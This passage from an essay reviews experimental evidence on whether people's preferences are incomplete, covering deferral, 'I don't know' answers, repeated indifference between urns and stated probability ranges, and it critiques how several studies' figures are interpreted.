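Most experiments make it hard to discover whether people's preferences are in fact incomplete, because they force people to choose. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) describes a 2006 experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer in which participants could postpone a choice between a risky prospect and a sure amount until a later session. Participants sometimes did so even when it cost them a little, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer took as a sign of true indecisiveness.

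But someone may postpone a choice for other reasons. Her preferences may be unstable, she may like keeping her options open, or she may need time to learn what she wants (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, *Difficult Decisions*, 2025). *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, compares people who had to choose with people who could defer. For most of those who deferred, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximization did.

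Nielsen and Rigotti tried a more direct approach by letting people say they didn't know how they ranked two options. They recruited 639 participants online and showed them pairs of gambles whose payments depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid 14 dollars if it wasn't a verb and 2 dollars if it was. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer that they didn't know.

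To give participants a reason to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's preferences. If one of these comparisons counted for payment, the participant got the gamble she would prefer in some other choice, according to the estimate. They left "I don't know" answers out of the estimate, so a participant had a reason to say "I don't know" when any other answer might have been misleading.

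Of the 639 participants, 39% said at least once that they didn't know, but they said so in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave this answer did so 3.3 times on average, and one person did so 17 times. The answers were concentrated in fewer people than accidental clicks would produce. If everyone had the same small chance of clicking the wrong button, about three quarters of participants would have given the answer at least once.

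Most relevant for the worker, Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they want to take, and not from their beliefs. Among participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% said at least once that they didn't know, compared with 43% of those who weren't sure. When the researchers told a new group the exact probability, about the same share gave that answer.

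Participants also made the same comparisons without the option of saying that they didn't know or were indifferent. They then violated transitivity far more often, and 95% of them reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions. Nielsen and Rigotti treat such reversals as indirect evidence of incompleteness, and by that standard only 2% of participants showed no sign of it.

This 98% figure is much weaker evidence than the 39%. With 50 comparisons, a person who reversed herself by accident 6% of the time would have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once. Reversals were most common on the questions where other participants most often said they didn't know, which suggests a shared cause. But that cause could be the difficulty of the questions, which also leads to mistakes.

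Participants also couldn't teach the algorithm that they would rather randomize, as Halevy and colleagues point out. A hedger who preferred a mixture to both gambles might therefore have chosen "I don't know" even though her ranking was complete. The figures may not carry over to other choices, either. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% of participants said at least once that they didn't know.

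### Choosing "indifferent" more than once

In their 2015 paper, Cettolin and Riedl used choices rather than direct questions to study whether people could compare two options. Participants made 21 choices between two urns, each of which could pay 15 euros. The first urn had a known chance of paying, which fell from 100% to 0 in steps of five percentage points. The second contained red and black balls in unknown proportions and stayed the same throughout. Participants could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

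Someone with a single prior should be indifferent at most once, when the known odds match her estimate for the unknown urn. So should someone who follows maxmin, because that rule gives the unknown urn one value, and mixing a bet with a lottery whose odds are known doesn't hedge it. But if a person thinks the chance of red is between 33% and 47%, and can't compare the urns when the known odds fall inside that range, she may choose the random device at 35%, 40% and 45%.

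Cettolin and Riedl recruited 55 participants but excluded 20 who had made obviously bad choices, such as turning down a certain prize. They report similar results with everyone included. Of the remaining 35, 48% chose the random device more than once. Most of them did so in consecutive rows, as we would expect if they had a range of probabilities in mind.

To check whether these participants were just careless when the options were close, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure 7.50 euros for another group. In that group, 90% chose the random device at most once. In a third version, they raised the unknown urn's prize to 20 euros. A 33% to 47% range for the chance of winning the larger prize corresponds to higher known odds of winning the smaller one, and participants did choose the random device at higher odds. They also chose it slightly more often, an average of 2.6 times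 rather than 2.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These results count against simple error, but someone with complete preferences could still choose the random device repeatedly because she likes randomizing. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), adds an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. According to Halevy and colleagues, the experiment measured how much participants would pay to randomize. Cettolin and Riedl took it as a sign of incomplete preferences when someone repeatedly chose to randomize but wouldn't pay anything to do so.

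Cettolin and Riedl say in one abstract that about half of their participants behaved consistently with incomplete preferences, but Adeney summarizes their finding as about 16% whose behaviour fits both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomizing. The published abstract largely explains the difference. It reports that about half of the participants showed a pattern that the standard complete models can't explain, and that Cettolin and Riedl then divided that half into three groups.

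| Behaviour consistent with | Share of those showing the pattern | Rough share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences only | About 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A preference for randomizing only | About 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Both | The rest, about 1/6 | 1/12 |

Adeney's 16% matches the last row, as a share of those who showed the pattern. It counts people who fit both explanations, so it doesn't measure how common incomplete preferences are. The best estimate from these figures is that incomplete preferences explain the behaviour of about a quarter of all participants, or a third including those who fit both. The samples were small (the 48% in the first experiment represents 17 people), so these shares are only approximate.

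The test also depends on how people complete their preferences. An agent with conflicting selves who completes her preferences cautiously may be willing to pay for a mixture, as many of Ong and Qiu's receivers were. Cettolin and Riedl's test would count her as having complete preferences and a taste for randomizing, even though she has that taste because her preferences are incomplete. And someone with complete preferences might look indecisive if the most she would pay for a mixture is less than the smallest amount on offer.

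### Answers that no convex ranking explains

Halevy and colleagues wanted evidence that a complete ranking couldn't explain, even if it belonged to a cautious hedger. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet 30 Canadian dollars on which was larger. For each shape, a student also stated how good a lottery's odds would have to be for her to prefer it to a bet on that shape, giving either a single number or a range. The computer then drew the lottery's odds. She got the lottery if the odds were above her range and the bet if they were below it. If they were within the range, a fair coin chose between the two. In a third question, she could bet on either shape or randomize between them.

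Suppose a student answers 45% to 55% for both shapes. At odds of 55%, she chooses an even mixture of the lottery and a bet on the left shape over the lottery, and she does the same for the right shape. If her ranking is complete and convex, then a 50-50 combination of these two mixtures must also be at least as good as the lottery.

But the combined mixture gives her the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. One of the bets always wins, so her overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.525. She would have to like a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as much as a 55% chance, which makes no sense if she wants to win. The same calculation shows that when her two ranges have the same upper limit, that limit can't be above 50%. Halevy and colleagues prove similar limits for other answers using only mild assumptions.

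| Answers in a round | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|
| Single numbers, consistent with expected utility | 53% |
| Single numbers, not consistent with expected utility | 6% |
| At least one range, consistent with a complete, convex ranking | 23% |
| At least one range, not consistent with any such ranking | 18% |

In the rounds where students gave a range, 43% of their answers were inconsistent with every complete, convex ranking that satisfies the mild assumptions, and 90% were inconsistent with a narrower class of theories, which includes most of the usual models of caution about beliefs. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the results were similar when Halevy and colleagues kept only the students who had answered three easy check rounds correctly, and students took longer over the rounds in which they gave ranges.

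These answers show only that at least one assumption fails, which might be convexity or the weak form of transitivity that Halevy and colleagues use. Some students may also have given a range to express how unsure they were, without thinking about the coin toss it would lead to. Halevy and colleagues test several other explanations and find them insufficient, so incomplete preferences are a plausible explanation for these rounds, but not the only one.

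The students all preferred more money to less and were unsure only about the size of the shapes, so they were more like the buyer who doesn't know the chance of snow than the worker who is torn between money and fairness. The test also can't detect a torn person who has found a cautious rule for choosing. If the worker hedged consistently, her answers would look like those of someone with complete preferences.
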